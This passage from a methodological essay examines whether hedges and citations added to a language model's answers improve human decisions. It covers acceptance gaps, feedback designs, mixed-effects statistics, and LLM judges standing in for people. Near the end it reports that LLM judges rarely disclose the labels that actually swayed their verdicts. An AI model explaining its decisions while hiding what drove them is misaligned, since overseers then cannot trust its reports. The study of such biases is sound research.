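That result may not be dependable, however. In her 2015 experiment, Smalarz again found that feedback increased the share of witnesses evaluators believed, from 49.7% to 58.5%, but it didn't significantly reduce their ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Across all conditions, evaluators believed 64.0% of accurate witnesses and 43.9% of mistaken ones.

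### What people do after rejecting an answer

The acceptance gap doesn't show whether people end up better off. Compared with the unsteered model, random hedges prevent 56 wrong acceptances but also prevent 104 right ones. If people who reject an answer go without one, random hedges help only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.9 times (104/56) as much harm as accepting a right answer does good. Informative hedges prevent 88 wrong acceptances and 72 right ones, so they help if the ratio is above about 0.8. They also beat random hedges whatever the ratio, with 32 more right acceptances and 32 fewer wrong ones.

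Whether people are helped therefore depends partly on the stakes. Random hedges may do harm when someone is settling a bet about a film but help when someone is choosing a drug dose. Researchers could vary the stakes by changing how much of a bonus participants lose for a wrong final answer. They should measure acceptance again at each level, because people may check more when they have more to lose.

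People who reject an answer may also look for a better one. Suppose they find the right answer with probability r, whether or not the AI was right. The number of right final answers is then

right answers accepted + r × answers rejected

An expert or someone with a good reference book might have an r of 80%, and a novice without one an r of 40%.

| Right final answers (of 1,000) | Unsteered | Random hedges | Informative hedges |
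|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, r = 40% | 580 | 540 | 572 |
| Expert, r = 80% | 652 | 676 | 708 |

Random hedges improve on the unsteered model when r is above 65%, and informative hedges do so when r is above 45%. The novice does slightly worse even with informative hedges, because the hedged answers are right 43% of the time and the novice's own answers only 40%. This fits the earlier finding that better-matched wording improved people's judgements of a model's answers but not the accuracy of their own answers.

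The experiment should therefore include both experts and novices, and let some participants use outside sources. The group without an AI gives a rough estimate of r, though people may reject the AI's answer mainly on questions they find unusually easy or hard. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found in interviews that expertise and stakes both influence trust, but a qualitative study can't show how large their effects are.

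Experts and novices may also differ in how readily they accept an answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models changed people's beliefs in 89% of final trials without feedback when people started with low confidence, and in 44% when they started with high confidence. The two figures come from separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gap.

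The questions should have more than two possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so whether people accept the AI's answer determines their final decision. If the AI is right half the time, people's accuracy is 50% plus half the acceptance gap. Most real questions are harder. A reader who rejects the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation, for example, still doesn't know the right one.

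### When a marker raises acceptance of everything

Suppose steering adds a citation to every answer from the unsteered model, and people become five percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. They now accept 538 right answers and 332 wrong ones, which raises overall acceptance from 82% to 87%. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is still 7 points. The citations have reassured people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

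This could still improve decisions. The 50 extra acceptances are right 60% of the time, so people benefit if r, the rate at which they would find the right answer by themselves, is below 60%. A novice with an r of 40% gains 10 right answers per 1,000 questions, while an expert with an r of 80% loses 10.

Checking sources could change the result considerably. Suppose people check the source for one in ten of the answers they would otherwise accept, and checking always exposes a wrong answer and never casts doubt on a right one. They would then accept about 299 wrong answers instead of 332, and the gap would widen from 7 to 15 points. Real sources won't expose every error, but the calculation shows why researchers should record who checks and compare citations that lead to useful sources with citations that don't.

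Information meant as a warning can reassure people too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with a language model that was right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading over uncertain words.

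Shading raised people's average agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0% but didn't improve their accuracy. The researchers estimate that agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong, so the gap stayed at 31 points.

Scores for each step didn't significantly change agreement, but people opened fewer links and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants judged the answer from the uncertainty display instead of looking for outside evidence. Their accuracy was about the same as that of people who saw no uncertainty information, so checking less saved some effort without obvious harm. Checking less could be more harmful where outside sources are better than the model's own estimates. The three displays also measured uncertainty in different ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the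 level of detail.

### Letting people see the errors

A single session without feedback measures how people respond to hedges based on what they have learned elsewhere. Testing whether they can learn what a particular model's hedges mean requires repeated rounds in which they see the correct answers.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* supports testing people both with and without feedback. People who received feedback adjusted their reliance to how good the model was, for both open-ended advice and fixed hints, but those without feedback did not adjust significantly. People didn't adjust in the same way to advice from other participants, so findings about human advisers may not carry over to models.

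A suitable design has three stages. Participants first judge answers without feedback, then judge another set and see the correct answer after each one, and finally judge a new set without feedback. Half of each group should get no feedback in the middle stage. Otherwise, the effects of practice or fatigue could be mistaken for learning.

If the hedges are informative, people should learn to rely on them more. If they come to accept 95% of confident answers and 30% of hedged ones, the gap grows from 17 to 27 points. With random hedges, people may learn that the wording means little and accept both kinds of answer equally often, which would reduce the gap to zero.

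The middle stage has to be long enough for this learning. With informative hedges, confident answers are right 85% of the time and hedged ones 43%. By the formula used earlier for checking a model's hedges, someone would need to see about 17 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With random hedges, the rates are 65% and 57%, and they would need more than 500 of each. A stage of about 40 questions could therefore teach people to use informative hedges, but few would notice the difference with random ones.

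Researchers should compare people's confidence with their accuracy throughout a test. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people over ten rounds. In the group that saw a model's answer and its confidence, people's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, while their own confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%. The model helped them, but it raised their confidence more than their accuracy, so their average overconfidence grew from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

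### Allowing for differences between people and questions

Some people accept almost everything a model writes, and some questions fool almost everyone. If an analysis ignores these differences, a group of trusting people or a set of unusually tricky questions can look like an effect of steering.

The usual remedy is a statistical model with *crossed random effects*. It estimates how much people differ in their general willingness to accept answers, and how much questions differ in how acceptable their answers seem. The effects are "crossed" because each person judges many questions and many people judge each question. For acceptance, the model is

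log-odds of acceptance = arm + correctness + arm × correctness + person + question

The log-odds are a rescaled probability that can take any value. The "arm × correctness" term matters most because it shows whether steering changes the difference in acceptance between right and wrong answers. Researchers should convert the results back into an acceptance gap, since percentages are easier to understand.

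Repeated judgements by the same person provide less information than the same number of judgements by different people. Suppose 100 people each judge 20 answers, and a fifth of the variation in acceptance comes from differences between people, the proportion that Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their experiment. For estimating average acceptance, the 2,000 judgements are worth only about

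2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 417

independent ones. The acceptance gap loses less information, because it compares right and wrong answers judged by the same person, and that person's general level of trust largely cancels out.

Questions need the same treatment. Smalarz's analysis included random effects for evaluators but not for witnesses, so we can be less confident that its results apply to other witnesses. Villavicencio and colleagues allowed for differences among both people and questions, but they used only eight questions, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. With so few, one unusually persuasive wrong answer can noticeably change the gap. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by preparing both a right and a wrong answer to every question. A steering experiment that uses the model's own answers can't do that, so it should draw on hundreds of questions and give each participant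 a different selection.

People may also respond differently to hedges. One person may reject every hedged answer while another doesn't notice the hedges. Statisticians handle this with *random slopes*, which let the effect of a hedge vary from person to person. Villavicencio and colleagues left these out because eight answers per person were too few to estimate them reliably. Twenty or more answers per person would make random slopes more practical.

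Researchers would need roughly 830 independent judgements per group, or about 42 people judging 20 answers each, to distinguish the gaps of 3 and 17 points in the example. They would need more if people vary in how they respond to hedges. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many judgements.

### Can a language model stand in for people?

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to judge answers instead. The model can act as a *grader*, which compares an answer with the correct one and should ignore hedges. It can also act as a *simulated reader*, which predicts whether a person would accept the answer and should respond to hedges only as much as people do.

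Older models often marked correct answers as wrong when the answers contained hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment in which models had the correct answer to each question and judged GPT-4's answers with and without added hedges. The hedges reduced the share of right answers that GPT-4o marked as right from 92.7% to 73.7%. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, but for GPT-4-turbo it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

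Human graders were almost equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). They also had the correct answers, so the result doesn't show that readers ignore hedges when they have to decide for themselves.

The bias can reverse a comparison between models. When Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to only GPT-4o's answers lowered this to 22.8%. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar bias in simulated job interviews, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated hedged answers as showing less technical understanding than confident answers with the same content.

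References can bias newer judges in the opposite direction. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) had models judge pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. One answer in each pair also had source labels or other signs of evidence. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Source labels had a stronger effect than extra length.

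Not every judge favours references. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that adding genuine references didn't raise the scores GPT-4o-mini gave, and that the model often marked answers down for unnecessary citations. A correction that works for one judge could therefore make another worse.

Telling a judge to ignore citations is also risky. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, strict instructions removed the preference for citations, but the judges then declared ties between answers that differed in quality. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 identified the better-reasoned answer in only 2% of such pairs. A two-step method largely solved this. The judge first summarised each answer's content and reasoning without the citation formatting, then compared the summaries. With this method, the commercial models chose the better answer 97–100% of the time, but it cost more than five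 times as much. In the first step, the judge also explicitly noted missing support, so that step may have included part of the judging.

Reading a judge's reasons won't reliably reveal its biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models favoured answers labelled as the work of experts or other people but rarely mentioned the labels when they explained their verdicts.

Models used as simulated readers can respond to the same markers as people, but by different amounts. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity of an answer's sources raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with human judges and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with four language models. Unlike the models, the human judges had access to the sources as well as the answers.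 People also preferred fewer citations overall. One model had the same preference much more strongly, and two showed no significant preference.

In the steering example, a simulated reader with exaggerated reactions would inflate the results. If it accepted 90% of confident answers but only 20% of hedged ones, informative hedges would appear to produce a gap of 29 points instead of 17.

Researchers should therefore test a judge against people before relying on it. Before using Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how decisive sentences sounded, Liu and Cohan compared its ratings with human ones. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a more formal method, which required the same people to judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement, so it suits an experiment in which participants see different answers.

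The test repeatedly draws three human judgements of each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the data show with enough confidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best prompt for each judge, they passed in 47.3%. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

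Passing this test would not be enough here. A judge could agree well with people on average but still react too strongly to hedges, so researchers should run the test separately on hedged and unhedged answers, and on answers with and without citations. Omar and colleagues also designed their main test for tasks in which people's shared judgement matters more than their disagreements, but disagreements matter when measuring acceptance. If half of the readers accept each hedged answer, a judge that gives one fixed verdict per answer can't reproduce that split. A simulated reader should therefore also match people's acceptance rates in each arm.

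### Combining the two results

The verdict depends on both the model test and the human experiment. The model test mainly compares the steered model's answers with answers that contain the same number of random hedges. The human experiment mainly compares the steered model with the unsteered one, because that is what people would otherwise use.

Higher accuracy can improve decisions without widening the acceptance gap, because people who accept answers at the same rates as before will accept more right ones. Informative hedges can also widen the gap without improving decisions, as they did for the novice in the example. In that case, readers have noticed the hedges but need a better source of answers.

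| Verdict | Model: accuracy and discrimination | People: trust | People: acceptance gap | People: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | At least one improves | May rise or fall | Wider, or unchanged if only accuracy improved | Better |
| Appearance only | Neither improves | Often changes | No wider | No better |
| Useful caution | Neither improves | Falls for right and wrong answers alike | No wider | Better, because errors are costly or people can find better answers |
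| Gain that users fail to notice | Discrimination improves | May not change | No wider | No better |
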